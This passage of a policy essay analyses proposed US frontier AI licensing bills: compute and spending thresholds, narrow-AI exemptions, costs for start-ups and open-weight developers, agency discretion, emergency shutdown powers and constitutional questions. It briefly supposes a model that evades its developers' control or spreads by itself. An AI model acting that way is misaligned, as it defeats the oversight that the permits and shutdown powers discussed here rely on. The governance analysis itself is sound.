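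The same difficulty arises in other laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts both the original training run and later modifications. This stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting one large run into several small ones. But a licensing law that copied the rule carelessly could make the start-up a frontier developer for adding one part in a hundred thousand to someone else's training run. A drafter can avoid this by counting earlier runs only if the same company, or one it controls, carried them out.

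The two bills differ most in how they treat the mid-sized company. Under the 2024 bill, it could start a $75 million training run freely and then have to stop because the model did well on one test. Its engineers and machines would then be idle or on other work until the agency decided. The company is not an ordinary software firm, but its model might be well behind the frontier. The 2025 bill does not apply to the company because it spends less than a tenth of the $1 billion threshold.

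The $1 billion threshold is ambiguous. The Center for AI Policy summarised the exemption as covering developers who "spend less than $1 billion on training", which might refer to one model or to everything a company trains. On the second reading, a company that trained fourteen models at $75 million each would not be exempt, even though none of them was close to the frontier. It is also unclear whether expenses such as failed experiments, safety tests and engineers' salaries count as training costs. *The Frontier Act*, a U.S. House bill, defines spending more explicitly, to include development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation.

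### Whether coverage would spread

The 2024 bill could come to cover more models without being amended. Developers keep getting the same ability from less computing power by improving their data, methods and model designs. Because the benchmark trigger stays at 80%, models trained with less and less computing power will reach it.

If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, it takes log(k) ÷ log(r) years to fall by a factor of k. Because r is uncertain, the table gives this time for both r = 3 and r = 6.

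| Fall in the computing power needed | At 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (from $1.5 billion to $1 billion at constant prices) | 4.4 months | 2.7 months |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

Suppose a model now needs 10^26 FLOP to score 80% on one of the listed benchmarks. At the slower rate, developers using 10^25 FLOP would reach that score in about two years, and developers using 10^24 FLOP in about four. By the fourth year, a permit requirement that began with a few companies would apply to any developer of general-purpose models with perhaps a couple of million dollars to spend.

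The part of the high-concern definition that refers to the frontier doesn't have this problem, because a system near the frontier one year falls behind it as the best models improve. The benchmark score and the clause on dangerous capabilities are fixed. That makes sense for dangerous capabilities, since a cheap model that helps people make a pathogen is no safer than an expensive one, but much less sense for a score on a general test.

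Officials could raise the score, but the bill's yearly review doesn't require them to. Chilson also objected to a "one-way ratchet", a clause that lets the administrator update rules but makes it hard to "weaken or loosen" them. He seems right that the clause favors stricter rules. Making safety rules hard to loosen can make sense when the danger is growing, but the drafters also did this for thresholds that will become too strict simply because AI improves.

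Under the $1 billion threshold, by contrast, efficiency gains move models outside the law, because developers can reach the same capability while spending less than $1 billion. Rising budgets may bring more companies under the law, but a company that spends $1 billion on training is not an ordinary developer.

The industry's complaint therefore fails against a threshold like the one in the 2025 bill, which would cover little if any harmless software. Critics can still worry that officials will lower the threshold later. The bill would let the agency update technical thresholds by regulation, including the definition of a developer that uses a lot of computing power. Congress could address most of this worry by reserving the power to lower the spending threshold for itself. The remaining suspicion, that governments always extend their powers, applies equally to a disclosure law with a threshold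 of 10^26 FLOP, although an extended licensing law would do more damage than an extended disclosure law.

The complaint against the 2024 bill depends on how the bill is drafted. The bill would cover far less harmless software, without exempting Aldgate, if the listed uses needed no permit, a start-up's duties didn't depend on the size of somebody else's model, the chip registry applied only to bulk sellers, and the agency had to raise the benchmark trigger as ordinary models improved.

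### What a high threshold misses

The same arithmetic is a problem for supporters of a narrow bill. If the computing power needed to match Aldgate's model falls by two-thirds each year and the price per operation stays the same, a competitor could match the model about four and a half months later for just under $1 billion and would need no permit. Cheaper chips would shorten that delay. After 2.1 years, matching the model would cost $150 million.

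Frontier laws that count operations also have this weakness. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that definitions based on FLOP may not last, because new model designs are making training more efficient. Training a model that first took 10^27 FLOP would take 10^26, the threshold in S. 5616, after 2.1 years at the slower rate of efficiency gains and 1.3 years at the faster one.

A developer can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The small model's training run may be cheap because the large model's developer has already paid for much of the work. The National Law Review reports that New York's RAISE Act defines "knowledge distillation" as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. A licensing law could use a similar definition to cover distilled copies of licensed models, though the agency would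 have to find out where a developer got its training data.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute and supported SB 1047, told SecurityWeek that the FLOP figure is "sort of the best thing we have". He argued that no test can easily identify the models that are capable enough to be dangerous. A developer can calculate computing power in advance, and officials can use it without taking anybody's word about what the model can do.

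The law could also plausibly be useful even if it misses the later, cheaper models. New dangers tend to appear first in the most expensive models, so requiring permits for those models lets officials see the dangers early. In the year or two before cheap copies arrive, the government could strengthen other defences. To guard against biological weapons, it might require laboratories to check who is ordering synthetic DNA, which would help whichever model had designed the sequence. Green-Lowe's organisation endorsed a 2024 bill to fund methods for doing this.

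The strength of this argument depends on whether anybody uses the delay to improve defences. A permit that keeps a dangerous capability off the market for two years achieves little if defences are no better when an unlicensed company releases the same capability. For some dangers, such as a model that evades its developers' control, it is hard to name a defence that would be ready by then.

Legislators could lower the threshold over time. To keep covering the same abilities at the slower rate of progress, the agency would have to cut the threshold to a third of its previous level every year, taking it from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in just over four years. But at 10^24 FLOP the law would reach well-funded start-ups and universities, as critics feared. After a few years, a bill can't both cover the dangerous models and apply only to the largest developers, so its supporters have to decide which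 of the two they are promising.

SB 1047 took an approach between these two. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also any model that its developer expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. A developer who reached that performance with less compute would still be covered. But because the performance standard stays at the 2024 level, the clause would cover more developers over time, much as the 80% trigger would. It would also require developers to predict a model's performance before training it, and an honest developer might get this wrong.

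The other possibility is to regulate large AI developers instead of particular models or their uses, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. A large company that found a way to train a dangerous model cheaply would still be covered. Start-ups would be reassured, since their status would depend on their own size. But the rule would not cover a small company that used an efficient method to train a dangerous model. If the 2025 bill's $1 billion refers to all of a developer's training, the bill comes close to this approach and would also cover a cheap but dangerous model from a company like Aldgate.

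### Narrow purpose, broad abilities

A narrow purpose is another way out of a narrow bill, besides computing power and spending. The 2024 bill has a fast track for such models, and the 2025 bill exempts "narrow AI with limited applications". Jules Robins, commenting on the 2024 bill, called the fast track a potentially huge hole, because a developer might train a very powerful model for a narrow task and end up with one that has broad abilities.

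His example was a model that predicts supply and demand. Economic forecasting sounds harmless and is on the fast-track list, but to predict the price of wheat well, a model has to anticipate droughts, wars, shipping delays, government policy and the behaviour of other traders. With enough data and computing power, the best forecaster might be a model that has learned a great deal about how the world works. Its developer could truthfully describe it as a forecasting tool and submit the short form.

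thezvi had thought of this loophole too. He wasn't sure that it would save a developer much under the 2024 bill, and he thought that the European Union's framework was much worse in this respect. His doubt seems reasonable, since a model with dangerous capabilities would still meet the definition of high-concern. The problem is that a two-page form gives the agency little chance of noticing them. Under the 2025 bill the danger is greater, because an exempt developer doesn't send in any form. A company could spend $2 billion on Robins's forecaster and argue that it had only one application.

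SB 53 has a similar gap. Its definition covers only models "designed for generality of output", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's chart, so a company could use its design documents to argue that a model isn't covered, regardless of what the finished model can do.

In the opposite case, a model's purpose and abilities really are narrow, but it is still dangerous. A system that designs proteins may be unable to write a paragraph and still help somebody make a toxin. An exemption for narrow AI would apply to it if "limited applications" means only that the system does one kind of work. S. 5616 avoids this problem because it also covers models designed for biology, although it would leave out any trained with less computing power than its threshold.

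An exemption for narrow systems could depend on what a system can do as well as its purpose. A developer above the spending threshold would have to test its forecaster on general tasks, as the 2024 bill already requires in the registration tier, and would lose the exemption if the model did well. The exemption could also lapse if the developer put the model to a new use, such as running a general assistant. A few extra tests would add very little to the costs of a developer spending more than $1 billion on training, and the weather service would not have to run them.

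## Costs for start-ups and open-weight developers

Complying with a licensing law could take a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's. Critics who speak for start-ups argue that licensing would therefore protect the largest developers from competition. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has made this argument repeatedly. Writing for the firm, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argued in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that steep compliance costs would lead to "a more concentrated AI market and fewer choices for consumers". According to a16z's *AI Model Facts*, a large platform may have thousands of lawyers, while a start-up may not have a general counsel.

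Jai Ramaswamy, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, wrote in The Information that the largest companies had used the Senate's forums on AI in late 2023 to advocate licensing structures that would "largely cut out competitors". OpenAI and Microsoft did call for licensing that year, but by 2025 their leaders were testifying against prior approval. They would have had good reason to keep calling for licensing if they had expected it to protect their market. Andreessen Horowitz has its own interest, since it invests in the start-ups it defends.

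The firm's policy staff also use the word "licensing" very broadly. In *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, McCune and Perault reasonably apply it to a rule that a model must reach a certain score before release, but they also apply it to voluntary schemes that give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Such schemes aren't licensing, because a developer could release its model without the certificate, and Perault admitted that it was "probably not exactly the right term". His worry about competition still makes sense, because a start-up that couldn't afford certification would face lawsuits that its larger rivals could avoid.

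Meta's complaint is about open-weight models. In July 2026 it joined Microsoft, IBM, Andreessen Horowitz and others in signing Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". The statement doesn't mention licensing, but requiring a permit to publish weights would restrict open models.

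Licensing would impose quite different costs on a start-up that builds on another company's model, a new company that trains its own frontier model, and a developer that publishes its weights, though these critics often discuss small developers as if they were all alike.

### Start-ups that build on other companies' models

The 2025 model bill would require nothing from a start-up that buys access to Aldgate's model and sells a product based on it. Aldgate might raise its prices, but probably not by much. If it spent $20 million on compliance for a model that earned $2 billion, and passed on the whole cost, prices would go up by 1%. A start-up that paid Aldgate $500,000 a year would pay another $5,000.

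S. 5616, Senator Romney's bill, is harder on these start-ups. It defines a covered developer as anyone who trains, "fine-tunes" or creates a covered model, with no minimum amount of work. The start-up that adapts an open-weight model to read contracts would therefore be a covered developer if the original model took more than 10^26 operations to train. Before selling access to its version, it would have to run the official evaluation and notify the Commerce Department. An exemption for small modifications would fix this.

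A start-up that relies on open-weight models could lose more if the agency stopped developers from publishing the best ones. It could still use older models, smaller models that need no permit, or foreign models, which many developers already use. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* estimates that Chinese open models accounted for as much as 30% of all AI usage in some weeks of 2025. Apart from this possible loss, the objection about cost fails for start-ups that the 2025 bill exempts.

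### Fixed costs for a new frontier developer

Moorgate, another hypothetical company, wants to train a general-purpose model and compete with Aldgate. Under the 2024 bill, the agency could require a permit applicant to pay for outside evaluations and audits, hire people to try to break into its systems, add watermarks to its model's output, and buy insurance.

Some of these costs are fixed, meaning they are about the same for a small model as a large one. An application takes a team of lawyers and engineers months to write in either case. Other costs rise with the size of the project, since a bigger data centre needs more guards and a bigger model costs more to test. If the fixed cost is F, the training budget is B and the other costs are a fraction v of the budget, compliance takes up F/B + v of the budget. Only the F/B term puts a small developer at a disadvantage, because it is larger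 when the budget is smaller.

The table uses invented figures. In the middle column, compliance costs $20 million regardless of the training budget. In the right-hand column, it costs $10 million plus 1% of the training budget.

| Training budget | $20 million, all fixed | $10 million plus 1% of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| $75 million | 27% | 14% |
| $100 million | 20% | 11% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 2% |
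| $1.5 billion (Aldgate) | 1.3% | 1.7% |

If Moorgate has $100 million to spend and all $20 million of its compliance costs are fixed, compliance takes 20% of its budget, against 2% for a company with $1 billion. That is a serious handicap, and the 2024 bill could impose it on any company whose model scored 80% on a listed benchmark. The 2025 bill would exempt Moorgate because it spends less than $1 billion. A spending threshold limits the burden because the fixed costs take the largest share of a covered company's budget when its spending is right at the threshold. With a $1 billion threshold and $20 million of fixed costs, that share is 2%.

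Appenzeller and Perault don't trust thresholds based on cost. They estimate that as much as 90% of a model's development cost comes before the final training run, in research, data preparation and failed attempts. A company with a $100 million final run might therefore have spent $1 billion in total, and a law that counted all of it would cover some companies that think of themselves as start-ups. a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup* similarly objects that some fast-growing start-ups could face the same compliance burden as the world's largest technology companies.

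This is a good reason to define "training" carefully, but it weakens the complaint about cost. If Moorgate has spent $1 billion, the $20 million is 2% of its development costs, not 20%. Appenzeller and Perault could rightly reply that a start-up has little to spare because it has already committed the money it raised to competing with larger platforms. But a company that can raise $1 billion can probably raise another $20 million.

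Their worry is more convincing when several companies contribute to one model. By their estimate, the final training run for one of DeepSeek's small models cost under $1,000, while all the DeepSeek and Meta research behind it cost closer to $1 billion. If the law counted everybody's spending, a start-up that made such a model would be treated as if it had spent all that money itself. According to the Center for AI Policy's summary, the 2025 bill's exemption depends on what the developer itself spends, so other companies' research shouldn't count.

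They would prefer a threshold based on revenue, because a company with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors. They mention a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold and a Colorado one with a $5 million threshold, which they consider far too low. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a revenue threshold would exempt a newcomer that raised several billion dollars and trained the most capable model in the world before selling anything. Congress could instead require audits based on spending or capability and use revenue to decide who pays for them.

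### How much compliance would really cost

Nobody has a reliable figure for the cost of a frontier licence. The Center for AI Policy listed a cost estimate among the supporting documents for its 2025 bill, but the bill's web page gives no figure and doesn't show whether the estimate covers companies' costs or only the government's.

Estimates for other AI laws don't help much. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, calls compliance-cost estimates "notoriously unreliable". AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* argues that official estimates may be too low, but it relies on language models' guesses about how many hours a company would need to comply.

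Whether licensing would deter new developers depends on its fixed costs, which are uncertain. For a developer just above the 2025 threshold, fixed costs of $5 million would be 0.5% of the training budget, too little to support a serious objection, but $100 million would be 10%, which could discourage some newcomers. A bill's supporters could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing a costed example of a single application.

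Application fees are easier to deal with. The 2024 bill exempts research, fast-track and open-source applications from fees and promises "support for small business", but doesn't set an amount. thezvi thought any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous. The exemptions are welcome, but Moorgate's main expenses would be staff, auditors and security, which a fee waiver wouldn't reduce.

Shared testing would help start-ups more. McCune and Perault suggest giving them access to benchmarking resources through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. They want a choice of benchmarks at a reasonable price, because they fear the largest companies would shape a single official test to suit themselves. S. 5616 also lets the government give frontier developers technical assistance and advice on reducing risks. Neither proposal would remove the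 fixed costs, but the government could pay for work that each newcomer would otherwise do alone.

### A newcomer's reputation and the risk of refusal

The 2024 bill also puts Moorgate at a non-financial disadvantage. The agency scores each applicant on its "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities" and on its resources, abilities and reputation. Aldgate can show how well it predicted what its earlier models would do. Moorgate has no such record because it has never trained a frontier model, and it can't train one without a permit.

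There is a sensible reason for these criteria. A promise to halt a dangerous training run is worth little from a company that would go bankrupt if it kept the promise. But thezvi, who supports most of the bill, thought that they could lead to "generally locking out newcomers". (They also leave room for favouritism, which is a question of how much discretion the agency has.)

The agency could get most of the same protection from requirements that a newcomer can meet. It could ask Moorgate to set aside enough money to survive a halted run, or accept forecasts that Moorgate's engineers had made for smaller models. S. 5616 avoids the problem because the Under Secretary may prohibit a model only for the risks it poses, regardless of its developer's experience. The bill also states that new requirements should not "bar new entrants", but this only expresses the view of Congress, and a rejected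 newcomer could hardly rely on it in court.

Insurance could be a similar obstacle. The 2024 bill gives credit for a plan to obtain liability insurance and lets the agency require such insurance. Thezvi liked this, and it would make developers pay for some of the risk they create. But an insurer would have little experience on which to base Moorgate's premium, and would probably charge an unknown company more.

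The agency might also refuse the permit after Moorgate has paid for the model. Suppose Moorgate raises $1 billion and its investors see a one-in-ten chance of refusal. If the model would be worthless without a permit, the expected loss is $100 million, five times the assumed cost of compliance. Aldgate takes the same risk with each new model, but after a refusal it can keep selling its old ones, while Moorgate might have to close.

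A law could reduce the risk of refusal by setting clear requirements before training starts. Thezvi wanted more of these requirements in the 2024 bill because he thought a company might build an expensive system and then be unable to predict whether the agency would let it deploy. But no drafting could eliminate the risk, because a permit that officials could never refuse would amount to registration. So the objection about new frontier companies holds for refusal under any licensing law, but whether it holds for compliance costs and reputation depends on the drafting.

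### Why published weights fit the 2024 bill so badly

The 2024 bill poses a more basic problem for developers who publish their weights, because most of what the agency considers before granting a deployment permit assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. thezvi counted eight considerations and concluded that a model with published weights must fail five of them. The table sets out his argument and compares such a model with one that the developer runs on its own machines.

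| What the agency considers | Developer runs the model itself | Developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model is robustly aligned | It can offer evidence about the version it runs | Users can train the alignment away |
| Tracing its use | It can keep records of accounts and requests | It can't see who is running a copy |
| Keeping it out of places without adequate AI safety laws | It can block users by location, though not perfectly | Anybody can pass on a copy |
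| Preventing later changes that add risk | It decides who may modify the model | Users can modify it freely |
| Monitoring it and shutting it down | It can do both | It can do neither |
| Whether the model could advance AI, spread by itself or help cause a catastrophe (three considerations) | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Thezvi concluded that if the government takes these considerations seriously, publishing the weights of a high-concern model has to be illegal. He thought any reasonable criteria for dangerous models would have the same result, and he didn't regard it as a mistake in the bill.

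The permit to possess weights creates another difficulty for open-weight developers, because they let anyone download the weights and so can't limit access to permit-holders. The people who download them would seem to need permits too. The bill also makes developers strictly liable for harm, so a victim needn't prove carelessness, and it explicitly rules out open source as a defence. Even a developer with a permit could be sued over versions of its model that strangers had altered.

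The drafters expected open-source developers to object and wrote a clause to address their concerns. It requires officials to consider fairly both the risks and the benefits of open-source frontier systems. The risks include the difficulty of withdrawing a model that later turns out to be dangerous, and the benefits include those of "voluntary, collaborative, and transparent development". The clause also forbids automatic decisions, so officials can't refuse a model simply because its weights will be public. Thezvi found this laughable because he didn't see how officials could assess such a model against the bill's criteria and then approve it.

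Green-Lowe cited the fairness requirement when he answered Chilson's criticism in Reason. He denied that the bill would force all open-source projects to track their users, and he pointed to the fee exemption. He was right that it wouldn't force all of them to, because most would never need a permit. But an open-weight developer that did need one would save the application fee and still get no credit for tracing its users.

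The clause might matter more than thezvi allowed, because the bill doesn't say how much each consideration counts. If all eight counted equally, an open-weight model could get at most three marks out of eight, or 37.5%. If officials gave two-thirds of the marks to the three questions about danger, a harmless model could get 67% even if it failed everything else. Some high-concern models may well be harmless, since a model can enter that tier by doing well on a general benchmark. Approving those would be reasonable, as there is little point in tracing or shutting down a model that can't do serious damage. So the 2024 bill might still allow some frontier weights to be published, but developers would depend on how officials weighted the considerations.

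### Could a dangerous open-weight model get a licence?

Supporters and opponents of open weights agree that developers cannot prevent all misuse of a model once its weights are released. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, objected to New York's RAISE Act, arguing that open-source developers "cannot possibly foresee and prevent every potential misuse of their models". Thezvi makes the same observation to argue that the most dangerous models should stay closed. The joint statement that Nvidia published in 2026 concedes that developers cannot control weights after release, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. This concession is stronger evidence than a critic's claim because many of the signatories publish or depend on open-weight models. The statement describes no safeguard that would survive retraining by a determined user.

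The signatories think the benefits justify the risk. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an open-weight model without training their own. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid dependence on one supplier. Outside researchers can look for faults. The signatories also argue that closed models are not automatically safe, since they can be stolen and can fail in ways outsiders can't see.

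Most of these benefits don't require publishing the most dangerous models. The statement recommends keeping frontier-scale models for frontier problems and using efficient, specialised models everywhere else. A factory or a school could use those specialised models under either model bill. The security argument is harder to answer. If attackers use advanced AI, network defenders need equally capable models, and some defenders can't send sensitive data to an outside company. A licensing law could let approved defenders run a model on their own machines under strict security. That would meet the most urgent need, but it wouldn't give the wider research community the access that the signatories want.

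A developer could make a dangerous model safe enough to publish by leaving the dangerous knowledge out of its training data. S. 5616 allows for this, because its safety standards can cover how a developer selects and processes training data. A model trained without detailed material on pathogens has no such knowledge for a user to unlock. But a user who had the material could train the model on it afterwards, so the agency would have to test how much work this takes. A hosted model doesn't need this test if the developer controls all retraining.

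The Future of Life Institute proposed a less demanding standard in 2024. Developers would test advanced open-weight models in secure conditions before release and would be legally responsible for taking "all reasonable measures" against harmful retraining. An open-weight developer could meet this standard, unlike the requirement to trace and shut down its model. But if no available measure works well, a developer could take every reasonable one and still release a dangerous model.

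A permit to publish is also effectively permanent, because revoking it wouldn't delete the copies that people had already downloaded. The 2024 bill's emergency power to seize weights would be no more useful. An official who has doubts about a hosted model can approve it and watch what happens, but a mistaken approval of an open-weight model can't be undone, which gives the official good reason to refuse.

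The objection therefore holds for open-weight models that could do serious harm. Almost any licence strict enough to be worth having would keep their weights private until someone found a safeguard that users couldn't remove. This would be a real loss for open-weight developers, and supporters of licensing should admit it. Thezvi admits this, while Green-Lowe's letter suggests that a fair process would be enough.

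Deciding whether to block a release is harder when people can already download an equally dangerous model. S. 5616 compares each model with what a person could do without any covered frontier model. An open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations wouldn't count toward that baseline, even if anyone could download it for free, so the Under Secretary could stop a developer from publishing a model that added nothing to the existing danger. Congress could change the baseline to include models already in circulation, but then one reckless release anywhere in the world would let every other developer publish something just as dangerous.

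## How much discretion the licensing agency would have

An agency that can refuse a licence can use that power for reasons unrelated to safety. Its officials might favour a company they like, punish one that has criticised the President, or demand more precautions than the danger justifies. This objection holds only if officials have room to act on such motives and nobody can correct them in time. Neither condition depends on how many companies the law covers, so raising the threshold doesn't answer the objection.

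A narrow bill could make favouritism harder to prove because the agency would decide so few applications. Suppose five companies each file four applications in a year and the agency refuses one of the twenty. Even without bias, there is a one-in-five chance that the refusal falls on the one company the President dislikes, so a court could infer little from it. If the agency decided thousands of applications, statisticians could look for a pattern in its decisions.

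### Scores, reputation and random panels

Under the 2024 model bill, the agency would score each application and write the rules for getting a permit. The bill lists what officials should consider but, as thezvi noted, mostly doesn't specify the criteria. If the agency decides not to require something on the list, it has to explain why. He mentions no similar duty when the agency does require something, so it would apparently have more paperwork to do when it leaves a requirement out.

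Scoring itself bothered thezvi, who feared that an application meeting seven of ten criteria would earn a permit no matter which three it missed. He preferred definite requirements, which would restrain both hostile and careless officials.

The marks for reputation, which put newcomers at a disadvantage, are also the most open to abuse. Thezvi took them to mean that a company could follow every rule and still not be entitled to a permit, and he thought this could be a step towards refusing one to Elon Musk. But he also saw why the drafters wanted officials to use their judgement. A company determined to get around technical rules usually can. If officials may never consider whether an applicant is acting in good faith, the rules have to be strict enough to stop the worst applicant, and every other company has to follow them too.

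A bill could solve that dilemma without scoring applicants on reputation. It could let officials count only specific misconduct, such as lying to the regulator, breaching an earlier permit or hiding a security incident. Musk's politics would then be irrelevant, though any violations by his company would still count.

Drawing panels of three at random stops the head of the agency from assigning hostile judges to a particular company. However, the head appoints everyone in the pool. If a share p of the pool would refuse a certain application, and panels decide by majority, the chance of refusal is roughly 3p² − 2p³. With 30% of the pool against it, the application fails about 22% of the time. A head who appointed new members until that share reached 60% would raise the chance to 65% without interfering in any draw. Long, staggered terms for panel members would slow such a change in the pool.

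A refused applicant can go to an appeals board, which may reconsider the application from scratch, and then to the courts. Thezvi thought this was backwards because repeated appeals suit a criminal trial, where the worst mistake is to convict an innocent person, while the worst mistake here is to approve a dangerous model. But Jules Robins, commenting on the same text, noted that a second official could also contest an agency head who wasn't being cautious enough. The appeals are probably the bill's most valuable protection for a company that fears abuse, and Neil Chilson complained in Reason that the bill shortens the time allowed for them.

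### Rules that are easier to tighten than to loosen

The Congressional Review Act normally delays a major new regulation, by 60 days according to thezvi, to give Congress time to reject it. The 2024 bill would let the administrator skip the wait by finding that this is necessary to reduce a major security risk. Congress could still reject the rule afterwards, so Chilson's claim that the bill tries to exempt the administrator from the Act is too strong. A President can already waive the wait by executive order in an emergency, and the bill would give an agency head a similar power.

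The clause on reissuing rejected rules is much harder to defend. An agency normally can't reissue a regulation that is "substantially the same" as one Congress rejected, but under the bill, a rule counts as different if it changes one material threshold or consequence by at least 20%. If Congress rejected a rule with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the agency could reissue it with a stricter threshold of 8 × 10^22 and put it into force immediately by declaring a security risk. Thezvi, who defends most of the bill, thought Chilson had a strong point here and that the drafters should remove the clause.

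The bill would also make stricter rules harder to overturn in court. A court can ordinarily set aside a federal regulation that the agency hasn't justified with a reasoned explanation. If the regulation tightened a definition or scoring criterion for frontier AI, the bill would require "clear and convincing evidence" either that setting it aside posed no major security risk or that the administrator had exceeded his authority. The first is close to impossible to prove when nobody fully understands the models, and the second is not much easier if the statute gives the administrator almost unlimited authority.

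This protection covers rules, not decisions on individual permits, so if officials took away a company's permit out of spite, the company could still appeal in the ordinary way. But in an industry with five applicants, it wouldn't be difficult for officials to write a scoring rule that hurt only one company, and the courts would have trouble striking it down.

Chilson also objected that the agency would be funded by the fines and fees it collected, which would give it a reason to collect more. Congress could send that money to the Treasury and fund the agency from the ordinary budget. It could also delete the 20% clause and restore the usual standard of court review. None of these changes would weaken the permit requirement, so the complaints about these provisions are sound objections to the 2024 bill but not to licensing itself.

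### How long an emergency shutdown could last

The published accounts of the 2024 bill's emergency powers give three different durations. Chilson wrote that the administrator could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months "on his own authority". Green-Lowe replied that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. Thezvi wrote that the President could declare an emergency of up to a year, which only Congress could extend.

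The one-year limit applies to the President, so it doesn't conflict with the other two figures. Chilson and Green-Lowe disagree about how long the administrator could act alone. Both could be partly right if an administrator's order can run for six months but ends after two unless the President approves it. In that case, "on his own authority" would be wrong after the second month. Two months is the better-supported figure because Green-Lowe's organisation wrote the bill and he was correcting this point specifically, although he overstated the bill's exemption for weather models in the same letter.

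The administrator could shut the industry down for two months, and a President who agreed could then keep it closed for another year, so a shutdown could last fourteen months without a vote in Congress. A newcomer like Moorgate, with nothing yet to sell, might not survive seven months.

During an emergency, officials could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware and halt frontier development. They could also take any other action consistent with the bill that the administrator "deems necessary" against an imminent major security risk. Reason adds that they could destroy hardware and software and have guards remove people from buildings. Thezvi accepted these powers reluctantly because he saw no other way to stop a system that had to be stopped at once, and he argued that the government can already do this in practice. If he is right, the statute matters mainly for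 the limits it sets, and its drafters should have been more careful with them. The clause that preserves the emergency powers refers to Section 11, which in thezvi's account deals with appeals, although the emergency powers are in Section 16.

Other bills are more specific about what counts as an emergency or how officials may respond. The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) defines as a present or impending one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security take a series of steps, from slowing a model down to shutting it off. A company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours.

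Congress could also pass either licensing or emergency powers without the other. The fear of an industry-wide shutdown is therefore an objection to the 2024 bill, and perhaps to the 2025 bill, which the Center for AI Policy says also includes emergency powers. It doesn't apply to a bill that only requires permits.

### Whether a licence is a prior restraint on speech

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute made a constitutional argument when he called the 2024 bill a "system of prior restraint". A prior restraint blocks publication in advance instead of punishing unlawful publication afterwards, and American courts almost never accept one. His argument works only if releasing an AI model is a form of speech and the First Amendment forbids this kind of licence.

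The closest precedent also involved an export licence. In the 1990s, officials told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, that he needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges held that his source code was speech. The panel struck down the licensing rules because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no meaningful review by a court. But it stressed that it was not treating all software as expressive. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the larger group never ruled. The opinion is therefore not binding, though its reasoning is still influential.

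Two later appeals courts agreed that code can be speech but gave it less protection. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption code online. The court held that the First Amendment covered his code, but that judges should also consider what the code does when run. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), the court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the unlocking and not any idea the program expressed. Under this approach, a law must serve an important purpose and not restrict much more speech than that purpose requires. Narrow scope does help with this test, because a permit rule for five developers restricts far less speech than one for five thousand.

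If a court treated a model as speech, the licensing procedure would matter a great deal. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), which concerned film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt review by a judge, and a censor who bears the burden of proof. The 2024 bill would probably fail all three requirements. It allows 60 days with no automatic approval and makes the applicant prove its case. However, Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002) held that a permit system that doesn't regulate the content of speech needs clear standards and access to a court, but not Freedman's procedures. A licence that depended on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen might fall under the easier Thomas standard, unless a judge decided that instructions for making a pathogen are content.

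These cases leave open whether model weights are speech. Weights are numbers that no person reads, which makes them less like Bernstein's source code, but people publish and study them. Whether a model's outputs are speech is also uncertain. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a trial judge was not prepared to treat a chatbot's words as speech at that early stage of the case.

The constitutional answer might also depend on what the permit covers. Publishing weights looks most like what Bernstein wanted to do, so a permit for open-weight release is the easiest to attack. Selling access to a hosted model looks more like running a service, and filling a data centre with chips hardly looks like speech. Duffield's "abjectly unconstitutional" therefore goes well beyond what the cases support, though his side would have its best chance against a bill with vague criteria and no firm deadline.

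The 2024 bill also directs courts to amend any part they find unconstitutional so that it still reduces security risks as far as the Constitution permits. The clause accepts constitutional limits, and thezvi thought all laws should work this way. Matt Mittelsteadt, whom thezvi quotes, instead read it as a claim that AI is too frightening for the Constitution to apply. The clause may achieve little, because federal courts usually refuse to rewrite statutes and prefer to leave that to Congress.

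### Whether Congress can hand over this much power

In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), which concerned power-station emissions, the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political importance. This rule is known as the major questions doctrine. The 2024 bill includes a clause meant to satisfy it in advance. The clause states that Congress intends the agency to reduce the major security risks of advanced AI by "any and all of the methods" in the bill, and that courts should interpret the bill broadly.

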